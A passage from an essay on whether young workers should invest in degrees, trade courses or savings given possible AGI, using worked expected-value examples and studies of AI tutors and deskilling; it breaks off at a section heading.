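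Dickens wouldn't be surprised if robot electricians were better than the best humans by 2029. Suppose that happens, robots also become better than the best humans at machine maintenance, and Daniel's extra pay stops at the end of 2029. If he takes the full-time course in January 2027, he will earn an extra $11,000 by then, $2,000 less than the course costs him. If he studies in the evenings for six months, he will earn an extra $10,000 at a cost of $7,000, so he can come out ahead even if capable robots arrive very early.

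Until robots can repair machines, they may also increase the demand for Daniel's skill, because a warehouse full of robots needs people to maintain it. The greater danger in the next few years may be competition from unemployed office workers crowding into short maintenance courses. Trades that take longer to enter are better protected from this competition, and an apprentice who earns a wage while training gives up less than a full-time student.

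### Broad and narrow skills

Since nobody knows which skills AI will learn next, Ruth could choose a degree that she can use in more than one kind of work. Suppose a narrow degree adds $30,000 a year in one field, where the obsolescence risk is 10 percent a year. A broad degree lets her move freely between two fields, each with the same risk. If the risks are independent, the broad degree is worth as much as the narrow one even if it adds only about $21,300 a year, almost 30 percent less, because she would lose the extra pay only if both fields became obsolete.

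The advantage disappears if one advance in AI makes both fields obsolete at once. The broad degree would then lose about $28,000. A model that writes well threatens both translation and copywriting. Pairing language skills with nursing is a better hedge than pairing them with copywriting, because an AI that translates perfectly still can't turn a patient over in bed. AGI that included capable robots would threaten both language work and nursing, so breadth protects her mainly against uneven progress before then.

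Krishnamurthi warns students against both specializing too early and taking too many courses. Students who specialize too early tend to chase whatever is in the headlines, which may be out of fashion by the time they graduate. Others take too many courses to do any of them properly, and then let AI do the work. They end up with a broad transcript but no depth in anything, so their breadth isn't a useful hedge. He also thinks people need depth to notice AI's mistakes, so he favors some exploration followed by serious study of one hard subject.

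General skills such as organizing work, getting along with colleagues and learning quickly are useful in almost any job, so they lose their value only if most jobs do. Ruth can also practice many of them while working or studying something else, so they take little extra time to learn. They may not be enough to get her hired, though, if an employer wants someone who can already do a particular job.

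### What could outlast superintelligence

Most of the skills in this debate keep their value only while AI is worse than people at them. Directing AI, noticing its mistakes and repairing its machines would stop paying once AI could do them better and more cheaply. Wong's argument would hold however much compute AI had, but only if AI never gained any first-hand skill.

Work that carries legal responsibility could keep its value longer, because a law can require a human signature no matter what AI can do. Todd gives chartered engineers and court lawyers as examples, and says doctors and lawyers have strong professional bodies that may fight to keep such rules. The extra pay would then come from the license, even if the knowledge behind it were no longer useful. That extra pay would last only as long as lawmakers kept the rule and limited the number of licenses.

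Todd also sees pressure to replace people in such roles. If an AI judge were more accurate and impartial than a human one and could rule at once at almost no cost, keeping the human would make justice slower and worse. Companies may also find other ways to take responsibility, such as insurance, which leaves customers with less need for an expert's signature. Catalini and colleagues report that in February 2026 ElevenLabs launched an AI voice agent with insurance against its mistakes, after simulated attacks were used to measure its risk.

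A preference for human company or human work could also survive superintelligence. Some people will pay more for live theater or a hand-knitted scarf because a person made the effort. But people often choose the more convenient option. Todd observes that most couples use recorded music at their wedding, even though most would prefer live musicians.

Even if customers strongly prefer humans, training might add little to what workers earn. If customers just want a person to pour their coffee, anyone can do it. Training would raise earnings only where customers wanted a skilled human, as concert audiences do, and concerts can employ only a limited number of violinists. Ruth's best case might be a hospital whose patients insist on a trained human interpreter. There, her degree would keep raising her earnings even after AI could interpret perfectly, as long as enough patients cared and somebody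 would cover the extra cost.

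## Should people plan only for the futures in which skills still pay?

Ruth could also leave superintelligence out of her planning. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, thinks AI could bring serious changes within two to five years, and he plans for that in his job. But in *Personal AI Planning* he says he mostly ignores this prospect in his private life. He saves for retirement and is raising his children for something like the world of the recent past. He thinks most futures with extremely capable AI look "either very good or very bad", and he doubts that his private choices would matter much in either.

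The same reasoning applies to getting a degree. Ruth won't need the extra pay if superintelligence brings plenty for everyone, and it won't help her if superintelligence brings disaster. The degree can make a difference only if neither happens, so she should decide whether to get it as if neither will.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recommended learning to code, partly because if AI wiped out the demand for coding, that would be "the least of your worries". On the forum LessWrong, a 19-year-old mathematics student posting as less wronger numb89 asked whether to leave university because AGI might arrive by graduation. One reader advised basing the decision on "the plausible worlds where the choice matters more".

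Kaufman is more careful about careers. If his children were a bit older, he would want to think hard about how AI might affect the fields that interest them.

### When the extreme futures cancel out

This reasoning works for some decisions. Suppose Ruth is certain to spend four years at college and is choosing between translation and nursing, which cost the same. If plenty or disaster arrives as she graduates, she will have spent the same money and time on either degree and gained nothing from it, so she can compare the two by how they do in the other futures. If she puts the chance of an extreme future at 90 percent, the expected difference between the degrees shrinks to a tenth of its size, but the same degree is still better.

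*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026), also posted on LessWrong, recommends a similar attitude to people who think AI will probably end in disaster: "Chase the value you can chase". Its author has planted two avocado trees, which normally take about a decade to bear fruit. The post compares such plans to taking an umbrella on a hike when there is a 10 percent chance of rain, which is useful if it rains but otherwise a nuisance.

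Most people would carry an umbrella at those odds because it weighs little, but they might leave a heavy tent at home. Ruth's decision about whether to go to college at all is more like the one about the tent, because going would mean giving up four years of pay whatever happens.

### The cost comes in every future

Economists usually compare choices like this by expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability and by how much it is worth to the person. For a degree, that gives

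value = *p*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>*G*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>*G*<sub>2</sub> + … − *C*.

*p* is the probability of each future, *G* is the present value of the extra pay in that future, *w* is how much a dollar is worth there compared with a dollar now, and *C* is the cost of the degree. In a future with plenty for all, *w* is close to zero, and in a disaster *G* is zero, so these two futures add little or nothing to the sum. But *C* isn't multiplied by a probability, because Ruth pays it before she knows which future she is in.

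At 3 percent interest, Ruth's degree costs $151,000, and forty years of extra pay are worth $620,000. If the extra pay comes only in ordinary futures, with total probability *p*, her expected gain is *p* × $620,000 − $151,000. She breaks even when *p* is about 24 percent. At 50 percent she has an expected gain of $159,000, and at 10 percent an expected loss of $89,000. If she ignored the extreme futures, she would expect a gain of $469,000 in both cases.

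This threshold is higher than the 10 percent in the earlier example with two stories because the extreme future here arrives just as she graduates, after she has paid for everything but before she has earned any of it back. If it arrived halfway through and she left at once, the threshold would fall to about 14 percent.

Borrowing has a similar effect. Suppose Ruth covers half the cost with loans at 3 percent interest that she starts repaying only after graduation. In a disaster she never repays them, and in a future with plenty for all she hardly notices the payments. She bears only half the cost in these extreme futures, so the threshold is again about 14 percent. But few lenders would give her enough to replace half her lost wages.

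*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) shares Kaufman's premise that the future will go very well or very badly, but gives the opposite advice. It tells readers to take the family trip to Italy now, because money saved for 2040 will add little to their lives if they are rich by then and nothing if they are dead. For people in their thirties or younger, the post recommends, in most cases, spending a dollar today rather than keeping it until after 2050.

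A degree also gives up money today for money later, so by this reasoning the extreme futures count against it. Kaufman is right that Ruth would gain nothing from her degree in those futures. But they make it less likely that she gains at all, and most of what she gives up is income she could have enjoyed before they arrived. The hedging post's author accepts this reasoning in a reply to a reader, writing that saving and investing make more sense the more likely the world is to survive.

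### Futures between plenty and disaster

Mowshowitz's remark about coding assumes that AI could end the demand for programmers only by changing nearly everything else too. That assumption looks less safe now than in 2023. Employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has already fallen relative to other jobs, while most of the economy has changed little. A programmer whose skill stopped paying in such an economy would still have to pay rent, and losing that income might well be their biggest worry.

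AI could also make many people poorer before it makes living cheap. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) argues that workers may lose their jobs years before prices fall far enough to make up for it. The essay cites the economist Robert Allen's figures for early industrial England, where output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 but real wages rose by only 12 percent, or about 0.2 percent a year, too slowly for most workers to notice. A country can therefore get much richer for sixty years without most of its people sharing in the gains. But England's machines still needed plenty of workers, so Ruth can't use its history to predict how far wages would fall after AGI.

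*thoughts on the eve of agi* (2025) uses the same method as Kaufman but plans for a different future. It sets aside futures the writer thought they couldn't influence, including one in which AI pursues goals of its own. It then singles out a future of extreme inequality, in which human labor is worthless but money can still buy AI labor, as one where "my choices may matter". Nobody's skills would pay in that future, but money earned beforehand could matter a great deal.

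How much it would matter depends on *w*, the worth of a dollar. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If Ruth became a hundred times richer, an extra $30,000 a year would be worth as much to her as $300 is now. If her income fell to a third of what it is now, each extra dollar would be worth three times as much. A little extra pay in a hard future can therefore matter more than a lot in a comfortable one.

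### How the best choice depends on the odds

Suppose Ruth is choosing between her degree, the three-month course from earlier, which costs $10,000 and adds $5,000 a year, and going straight to work. She considers four futures:

- **Ordinary:** both skills keep paying for forty years.
- **Uneven:** AI slowly takes over office work. The degree stops paying ten years after graduation, but the course keeps paying for forty years.
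- **Hard:** wages collapse in the year she would graduate, and governments redistribute little. Each skill adds a fifth of what it did before, for ten more years, and a dollar is worth three times as much.
- **Extreme:** plenty or disaster arrives in the year she would graduate, and neither skill adds anything of value from then on.

The table shows how much better or worse off she would be in each future than if she had gone straight to work, with each dollar valued at what it would be worth in that future.

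| Future | Four-year degree | Three-month course |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +$469,000 | +$106,000 |
| Uneven | +$79,000 | +$106,000 |
| Hard | −$13,000 | +$31,000 |
| Extreme | −$151,000 | +$8,000 |

In the hard future, the degree adds only $46,000 to her pay, but she needs the money so badly that it is worth $138,000 to her. If her greater need were not counted, her loss would be $105,000 instead of $13,000.

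The best choice then depends on how likely she thinks each future is.

| Ordinary | Uneven | Hard | Extreme | Expected value of degree | Expected value of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | +$219,000 | +$79,000 |
| 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | +$27,000 | +$51,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 15% | 70% | −$76,000 | +$26,000 |

With the probabilities in the middle row, leaving out the extreme future would lead her to the wrong choice. If she dropped it and scaled up the other probabilities so that they total 100 percent, the degree would appear to be worth $146,000 and the course $81,000, so she would choose the degree. But once she counts the 40 percent chance that her four years of study bring her nothing, the course has almost twice the expected value of the degree.

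The degree is also harder to justify when a cheap alternative like the course is available. If only the ordinary and extreme futures were possible, the degree would beat going straight to work once the ordinary future had a probability above 24 percent. For the degree to beat the course, that probability would have to be a little over 30 percent.

The course leaves her better off than no training in every row because it pays for itself in a little over two years. If superintelligence arrived after only one year, she would lose about $6,000 on it. I also assume that she can find work that uses the course, though competition from unemployed office workers could make that harder.

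Borrowing looks much worse once the hard future is possible. A loan protects Ruth if money stops mattering, but if she borrowed half the cost of her degree, she would have to repay it in the hard future when each dollar was worth three times as much to her. Her loss in that future would grow from $13,000 to about $164,000.

### Risk and regret

If Ruth skips college and the future stays ordinary, she misses out on $469,000. If she goes and an extreme future arrives as she graduates, she has wasted $151,000. Some people would choose the degree for that reason alone, since wrongly skipping it costs about three times as much as wrongly getting it. Decision theorists call this minimizing the maximum regret. The degree is still the choice under this rule if she can also take the short course, because the course could leave her $363,000 worse off than the degree would, while the degree could leave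 her at most $158,000 worse off than her best alternative.

This rule ignores probabilities. Under it, Ruth would go to college even if she saw only a 1 percent chance of an ordinary future, when she could expect to lose about $145,000 by going. To compare the two mistakes, she has to weight the size of each by its probability. A mistake that costs three times as much but is a third as likely deserves equal weight, which is where the 24 percent threshold comes from.

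*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* suggests a simpler test, which is to prepare only in ways that would be worthwhile even if nothing transformative happened for fifteen years. Ruth's degree passes because by then she would have had eleven years of extra pay, worth $249,000 today, and would be $99,000 ahead even if the skill became worthless the next day. The test guards against giving up too much for a forecast that turns out to be wrong, but not against doing too little about one that turns out to be right, since the degree passes no matter how likely Ruth thinks superintelligence is within five years.

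One person who had left university because of AI advised LessWrong user numb89, a student, not to do the same. They warned that AGI might arrive much later than numb89 feared, and that people who dropped out over a forecast might regret it. They didn't regret leaving themselves, but they had already finished a bachelor's degree and hadn't left to improve their own life. A first-year student who leaves to travel and enjoy a few good years has less to fall back on. Mowshowitz adds that people who have given up on a normal future may find it hard to admit a mistake, because the consequences of having been wrong are so unpleasant.

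Fear of regret can also mislead people. Ruth might vividly imagine being forty in an ordinary world and regretting that she has no degree. She is less likely to imagine regretting college after a disaster, which she might not survive, or in a world of plenty, where she would be too comfortable to care. In either case, college would still have taken four years that she could have used differently.

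Risk aversion can favor either college or work. A student with no savings gives up money when she has very little, so each dollar hurts more to lose. If a dollar is worth twice as much to Ruth while she studies as it will be later, her threshold doubles to about 49 percent. A student whose parents pay her living expenses may feel little of this hardship, and the bigger risk for her could be earning a high school graduate's pay for forty years.

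### A certainty from 1960

In a December 1960 speech about the nuclear arms race, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this a certainty. In *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, the mathematician Lin Lin (2026) recalls the speech while discussing the arrival of AI that does mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived. Lin asks what people who believed Snow should have done.

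The full text of Snow's speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, shows that his forecast was conditional. It described what would happen if countries failed to agree to stop nuclear tests, the arms race sped up, and China and several other states built bombs. Snow compared this with the smaller danger of signing an agreement that someone might break, and concluded, "Between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate."

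The ten years passed without a nuclear bomb exploding in war or by accident. During that time the superpowers kept building and testing weapons, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Snow's defenders could point out that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to ban all tests except those underground, so the future he warned of never fully arrived. But enough of his conditions came true to suggest he should not have used the word "certainty".

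Snow's mistake is good evidence that an intelligent, well-informed person can be far too sure about a disaster. It is much weaker evidence that the danger was small, because even if the chance of an explosion during those ten years had been one in three, the world would probably have avoided one. It is almost no evidence about AI, which could be more or less dangerous than nuclear weapons for unrelated reasons.

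A reader of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* doubted predictions of doom because people have made so many and almost all have failed. The author replied that the same reasoning would have led people to dismiss the risk of nuclear war, even though they had concrete reasons to take it seriously, such as the known power of the warheads. Counting failures is also misleading because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction that people can look back on has failed. Snow's forecast doesn't have this problem, because plenty of people could have survived a single explosion and remembered that he was right.

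A long list of forecasts is a better guide than one famous failure to how far forecasters can be trusted. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, a researcher named Albright had eight experts independently grade 100 technology predictions from the book *The Year 2000* on a scale from "Bingo" to "What?". Ruth would still learn more from a record like that about predictions of new inventions than about predictions of catastrophe.

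An eighteen-year-old who heard Snow speak could have made a sensible decision about college without knowing whether he was right. Suppose she faced the same costs and extra pay as Ruth, and believed that nuclear war would make her degree worthless in exactly ten years. She would have expected to lose only about $5,000 by enrolling, and she would have gained $469,000 if Snow was wrong. Ruth has a harder decision, because some of today's forecasters expect superintelligence before she could graduate.

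## Is it better to learn now, learn later, or earn and save?

At eighteen, Ruth could work for a while, save what she can, and decide about college later. Tyler Cowen's blog post *Why you should work much harder RIGHT NOW* argues for working harder whether AI lowers or raises the value of your skills. If AI will lower it, Cowen reasons, your pay today is high compared with what you will earn later, so you should work more now. If AI might raise it, you should start learning AI skills now. One of Cowen's readers imagined the best maker of horse carriages in Belgium when the car arrives, who can take as many orders as possible before the trade dies, or get a car and learn to fix it.

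People can't earn wages during the hours they spend studying, though. If pay is about to fall, an hour in class costs more than it seems to, because the student gives up one of the last well-paid hours. Cowen's case for working harder is therefore also a case against long training, unless the training leads to work that will still pay well. Ruth's degree would take up four of the years in which she could still earn normal wages.

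Her expectations about her total income matter too. People who expect to be poorer usually want to work and save more, and people who expect to be richer want more free time. Economists call this the income effect. It strengthens Cowen's advice if Ruth thinks AI will cut her pay, and weakens it if she thinks AI will raise her pay, because she can then afford to work less now. If pay rises steeply before it falls, as in several economists' models, the best years to work hard are still ahead, and she may do better to train before they arrive.

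Cowen notes that extra effort doesn't raise pay in every job. Daniel's $36,000 a year comes to about $17.30 an hour. If the warehouse pays time and a half for overtime, ten extra hours a week for a year would earn him $13,500 before tax, slightly more than the full-time maintenance course would cost him. On a fixed salary, the same 520 hours would earn him nothing unless they led to a promotion. He could instead use 300 of those hours to take the course in the evenings and have 220 left over.

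A Swiss tax reform created a situation close to the one Cowen describes, in which people know that their pay is high for now. Each canton left two years of income untaxed while it changed its tax system. Martínez, Saez and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Intertemporal Labor Supply Substitution?*, found that a temporary 10 percent rise in take-home pay increased wage earnings by only about 0.25 percent and didn't lead more people to take jobs. The self-employed reported a larger increase, but most of it was probably tax avoidance. Perhaps the Swiss couldn't get more hours, or didn't want them. The study is better evidence of what people do than of what Ruth should do, because someone who expects to lose most of their pay for good has a stronger reason to work than someone with a two-year tax break.

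### What waiting is worth

Option value is the gain from being able to decide later, when you know more. Suppose a course costs 10 and has an even chance of paying 30 or nothing. Signing up now is worth ½ × 30 − 10, or 5. Now suppose that by waiting a year you would learn whether the course will pay, but would lose 3 in income if it does. You would take the course only if it was going to pay, so waiting is worth ½ × (30 − 3 − 10), or 8.5. Waiting is better as long as the lost income is less than 10.

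All of that gain comes from what you learn during the year. If you learned nothing, waiting would be worth 3.5, because you would face the same gamble with less to win. If the year brought a hint that was right 80 percent of the time, waiting would be worth 5.8, barely more than signing up at once. The hint has to be right at least 74 percent of the time for waiting to be the better choice.

Ruth could also enroll and reconsider after a year. Her two stories from earlier are equally likely. In one, AI never affects the value of her degree, and in the other, it brings a 20 percent risk of obsolescence each year. The table shows what each plan is worth if she learns over the coming year which story is true, and if she doesn't.

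| Plan | The year settles the question | The year doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Enroll now, reconsider after a year | $217,000 | $208,000 |
| Work for a year, then decide | $224,000 | $203,000 |

Waiting is better only if she thinks there is more than about a 44 percent chance that the question will be settled within the year. That seems too high for a single year. She would learn a great deal about AI's abilities, which are changing fast, but she needs to know what employers will pay graduates. Four years after chatbots became popular, economists still disagree about how much AI has affected graduates' pay.

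She also has to be sure she can still enroll later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, repeats a warning that people see options where none exist. A company has a real option only if it has a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a genuine decision left to make. If Ruth's college won't hold her place or her scholarship, the $224,000 figure is too high.

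In the same model, a company can also run a small trial before committing. The trial is worth paying for only if it changes what the company can do when it has to decide. For Ruth, a summer course in translation would be a useful trial if it counted toward the degree or showed her that she disliked the work.

### When the pay comes only at the end

The table assumes that Ruth gets nothing for completing only one year of college. But some programs award a certificate partway through, and WashU's *College remains a strong investment* reports that students who completed undergraduate certificates earned roughly $5,000 a year more, after debt payments, than those who started but didn't finish. If Ruth's first year earned her a certificate worth that much, with the same risk of obsolescence as the degree, enrolling and reconsidering would be worth $225,000, more than waiting even if she were sure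 that the year would resolve all her uncertainty.

With most degrees, though, pay jumps at graduation by more than an extra year of classes seems to explain. Economists call this the sheepskin effect, because diplomas were once made of sheepskin, and one explanation for it is signaling.

In signaling theory, employers struggle to tell which applicants are capable. Suppose a degree adds $200,000 to a person's pay over a career. It costs a capable student $150,000, counting fees, lost wages and effort, but would cost a less capable student $250,000 because they would need more time and help. Only the capable student enrolls. Employers can then safely pay graduates more, even if the college taught them nothing, because finishing the degree shows that they are capable.

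The jump could also come from ability alone, if the people who drop out are less productive and employers can see this for themselves. A blog post (Econlib, 2012) explains how to tell the two accounts apart. If ability explains the whole jump, employers can easily spot a "diamond in the rough" who had everything needed to finish but didn't, whereas if signaling explains it all, they can't spot such a person at all. A capable student who leaves because of AI would lose little in the first case. In the second, employers would treat her like any other dropout, and explaining her views on superintelligence might not help.

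The truth is probably a mixture, and comparing people who finished with similar people who didn't gives some idea of what finishing is worth. The EDU Ledger describes a study that matched the two groups by region and major and found that those with degrees earned about $8,000 a year more, even after loan payments. Matching on region and major can't remove every difference in ability or persistence, so the true effect of finishing may be smaller. If finishing adds $8,000, a student with one year left should finish only if the obsolescence risk is below about 15 percent a year, compared with 53 percent if it adds the full $30,000. The $8,000 figure covers several kinds of degree and people who left at different stages, so it is a cautious estimate for a student with only a year left.

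AI may change the value of a degree as a signal to employers. A degree shows less about a student's ability if a chatbot could have written the coursework. But employers who receive hundreds of polished applications written by AI may rely more on a diploma, because it is harder to fake.

A leave of absence is safer than dropping out because Ruth could still finish. It has option value only if something she might learn while away could change her decision. With one year left and an extra $30,000 a year in pay if she finishes, she does better to finish in both scenarios, even the one with a 20 percent yearly risk, so a leave would only delay the extra pay. A leave after her first year could make sense, because in the 20 percent scenario she would do better not to go back.

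### Waiting for better teachers

AI tutors give Ruth another reason to wait, since they may make learning faster or cheaper in a few years. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The tools included coaches that answered questions with questions, simulated clients to interview, and unlimited practice problems. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools at once and which waited a term. On exams taken without AI, the tools raised students' scores by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The margin of error runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the gain could be tiny or very large.

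AI already matches human tutors over short periods. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave people an hour of help with questions from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched unrelated videos, and their gains were equivalent to those from expert human tutors. The result was less clear for the verbal questions alone. One AI tutor that matched the humans cost 7 cents a session, while human tutors typically charge $75 an hour. The researchers work for Handshake AI, which ran the study on its own platform. They tested people straight after the lesson, so the study didn't measure how much people remembered a month later.

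AI tutors may also improve by choosing better exercises. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students whose tutor picked the order of their practice problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam than students given a fixed order, without spending extra time in lessons.

But Ruth would save little by waiting for a cheaper tutor, because five-sixths of the cost of a typical degree is lost pay. To save much, she would need a shorter degree, and students in these trials got higher scores in courses of the usual length. Waiting could be worthwhile if colleges used better teaching to shorten degrees. Suppose the obsolescence risk is 10 percent a year, and a degree that starts two years from now takes three years instead of four. Waiting for it would be worth about $43,000, compared with $12,000 for enrolling now. If the degree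 still took four years, waiting would be worth only $9,000. If Ruth enrolled now, she would also benefit from any new tutors that appeared while she was a student.

Cheap tutoring could help Daniel much more. His evening course costs $4,000 in fees and $3,000 worth of free time. If an AI tutor could replace the classes, his break-even risk would rise from 47 percent a year to almost 100 percent, so the skill would need to last only about a year after he finished. He would still need a machine to practice on and an employer willing to believe he could repair one even though he had no certificate.

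### When AI does the student's work

Better tutors don't guarantee that students learn more. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomized trial at the University of Maryland with 30 instructors and 2,379 students. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. The university planned to give the tool to all 40,000 of its students and asked Liu to study it first, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*.

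Li and colleagues think their own tools worked because each instructor designed one for a particular class and kept adjusting it. This is plausible, but their trial was too small to show which designs helped. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since Li and colleagues counted only exams and the other study used final grades, which can include coursework.

How students use AI seems to greatly affect how much they learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those with access to ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterward and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later gain could more easily be due to chance. Most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. Those who had it write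 for them handed in much better essays, but a week later, working alone, they did no better than students who had never had access to AI. Only a handful of students used it this way, and they chose to do so rather than being assigned to.

Teenagers left to themselves seem to use AI mostly to do their work for them. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and they finished assignments 30 percent faster, but within six months their closed-book exam scores fell by 20 percent. About four-fifths of the AI users did their homework so quickly that AI was probably doing it for them, and the losses were concentrated in this group. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams.

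This was not a randomized trial, so it may overstate the harm if students who were already losing interest in school were quicker to take up AI. The estimated loss also shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by mid-2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting.

Ten years of records on mathematics students raise the same worry. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph exercises, which are harder to hand over. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25 percent, so a student who used to get 60 percent right would now get about 53 percent. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose sharply, which is hard to explain unless AI was answering.

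Experienced people may lose skills too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of doctors who check the bowel for precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, they found such growths 28.4 percent of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterward. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

Letting AI do the work can be reasonable, even for someone who wants to learn. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who can hand work to AI or do it alone and gain skill. In the model, patient people avoid AI while learning, and impatient people use it. The risk of obsolescence reduces the value of a skill's future benefits, much as a higher interest rate would, so someone who expects a skill to become obsolete soon has good reason to act like an impatient person. If a skill will be worthless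 in two years, having AI do the work may be better than spending one of those years learning to do it.

Their model also includes temptation. Resisting an easy reward lowers the value of a choice, in the simplest case by the square of the gap between the best immediate reward available and the one the person takes. Suppose that, working alone, a beginner can expect 0.4 now from a quick project or 0.6 later from a serious one. The serious project is worth 0.6 − 0.4², or 0.44, so the beginner chooses it. Then AI arrives, and using it on the quick project would bring in 0.8 now. If the beginner refuses to use AI, the serious project is now worth 0.6 − 0.8², slightly below zero, and the quick one is worth 0.4 − (0.8 − 0.4)², or 0.24, so the beginner switches to the quick project even without using AI. In other cases, AI leads people in the model to gain more skill, because temptation was holding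 them back before AI arrived.

### The jobs where beginners learn

Ruth would learn part of her trade only after graduating, by doing the simple jobs that senior people pass down. Junior lawyers review contracts for years before they advise clients. If AI takes over those tasks, someone who waits may find better tutors but no junior jobs. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, built a model of this problem. In it, workers' skill grows each year by

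δ × (*f* − τ\*),

where *f* is the number of tasks the occupation performs, τ\* is the number that technology has taken over, and δ is how fast people learn from each remaining task. (It has nothing to do with the δ for fading knowledge in Ben-Porath's model.) Workers eventually become managers, who use their skill and the technology to create new tasks.

Cheaper technology therefore takes away tasks that beginners learn from, but it also helps managers create new ones. In their numerical example, Afrouzi and colleagues set δ at 0.02, so skill would grow by 2 percent a year with one unit of tasks and no automation. If AI took three-quarters of those tasks and nobody created new ones, skill would grow by 0.5 percent. If AI took half a unit and managers created one new unit, beginners would have 1.5 units to learn from and their skill would grow by 3 percent.

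When people can learn a lot on the job, the same technology at the same price can lead to either a good outcome or a bad one. In the good one, skilled managers keep creating work, and beginners learn quickly and become skilled managers themselves. In the bad one, beginners learn little and become poor managers, who create little new work for the next beginners. As technology gets cheaper, the good outcome improves and the bad one gets worse. At low enough prices, it is always possible to end up in what the researchers call a human-capital trap, where technology does every task that beginners used to do and nobody learns anything at work.

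Ruth couldn't recognize the trap from starting salaries. Workers earn more per unit of skill in the bad outcome than in the good one, because people leave for management early and those who remain are scarce. They lose later because they have so little skill when they become managers. Companies make almost the same profit in both outcomes, so they have little reason to notice. Skill in the model is useful across a whole industry, so no single company gains much by leaving tasks for beginners who may go on to work for a competitor. Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize spending on new ones at the same rate. A tax on all AI could backfire by making new tasks more expensive to create.

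The model compares economies that have already settled down, so it doesn't show when junior jobs might disappear. It also assumes that human managers stay useful forever, which superintelligence could end. Still, young people's employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, as Ruth would expect if beginners' tasks were disappearing first. If she believes that is happening, she has a reason to get into her field soon. AI may make it easier to learn classroom material later, but the junior jobs may be gone by then. A degree with paid placements from the first year would get her inside a company sooner than one that leaves work experience until the end.

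### Skills or savings

Cowen suggests that people who work harder could also use the money to buy "the proper capital and land assets". Some people who expect AGI believe that money will matter more afterward than it does now. Today even a very rich investor can struggle to get results, because talented people are rare, hard for an outsider to recognize, and often unwilling to work on somebody else's project. The owner of a talented AI could make as many copies as they could pay to run. People who have only their labor to sell would lose their main way of getting money.

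Savings also earn the most in some of the futures where skills are worth the least. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages collapse but capital eventually earns 40 percent a year. At that rate, $10,000 grows to about $54,000 in five years. A skill pays off mainly if wages hold up, so savings can protect against a fall in wages when a second skill may not.

Even to match ordinary investments, training has to return more than the 3 percent interest used so far. If Ruth would otherwise put the money into shares earning 8 percent a year, their long-run average, her degree's break-even obsolescence risk falls from 11 percent to about 6 percent. For Daniel's full-time course, the break-even risk falls from 27 percent to about 22 percent. These lower figures apply only to money they would actually invest. Most of what Ruth gives up by studying is wages, and she would spend most of those on rent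 and food.

Savings could matter a lot if wages collapse. In the earlier example, where that happens as she graduates and each dollar becomes worth three times as much to her, the degree left her $13,000 worse off than going straight to work. That assumed she would spend her wages as she earned them. If she instead saved a third of what the degree costs, and the savings earned 3 percent, she would have that money when she needed it most, and the degree would leave her about $113,000 worse off than working. But few eighteen-year-olds on a high school graduate's pay could save that much.

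Savings can also fail in futures less extreme than those where an extra dollar hardly matters. A government facing mass unemployment might tax capital heavily, or property rights might not survive the upheaval. Ruth would also have to choose the right assets. Shares in AI companies may already be priced for AGI, and fast growth could push up interest rates, which would lower the value of long-term bonds. If she bought the whole stock market, she wouldn't have to pick a winner, but the biggest gains might go to private companies or landowners.

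The claim that capital will bring power after AGI also fits governments and billionaires better than it fits someone with $10,000. If large fortunes grew at 40 percent a year, a small saver earning the same return would never catch up. She would still have reason to save, because the money could pay for food and housing.

Savings keep options open. Ruth could spend them on a course in 2029, when she might know which skills still pay, but she couldn't turn a translation degree back into money if translators were no longer needed. However, savings can't get her a junior job, and there may be fewer of those by 2029.

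Daniel can avoid most of this choice by studying in the evenings and keeping his job. He could save some of his wages and still be able to repair conveyors by the end of the year.

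## What is a skill worth apart from the pay it brings?

The calculations for Ruth and Daniel included pay, fees and free time, but people also learn because they enjoy it, want to manage on their own, or hope to influence how AI develops. Expecting superintelligence soon weakens some of these reasons and strengthens others.

### Enjoying the lessons and enjoying the skill

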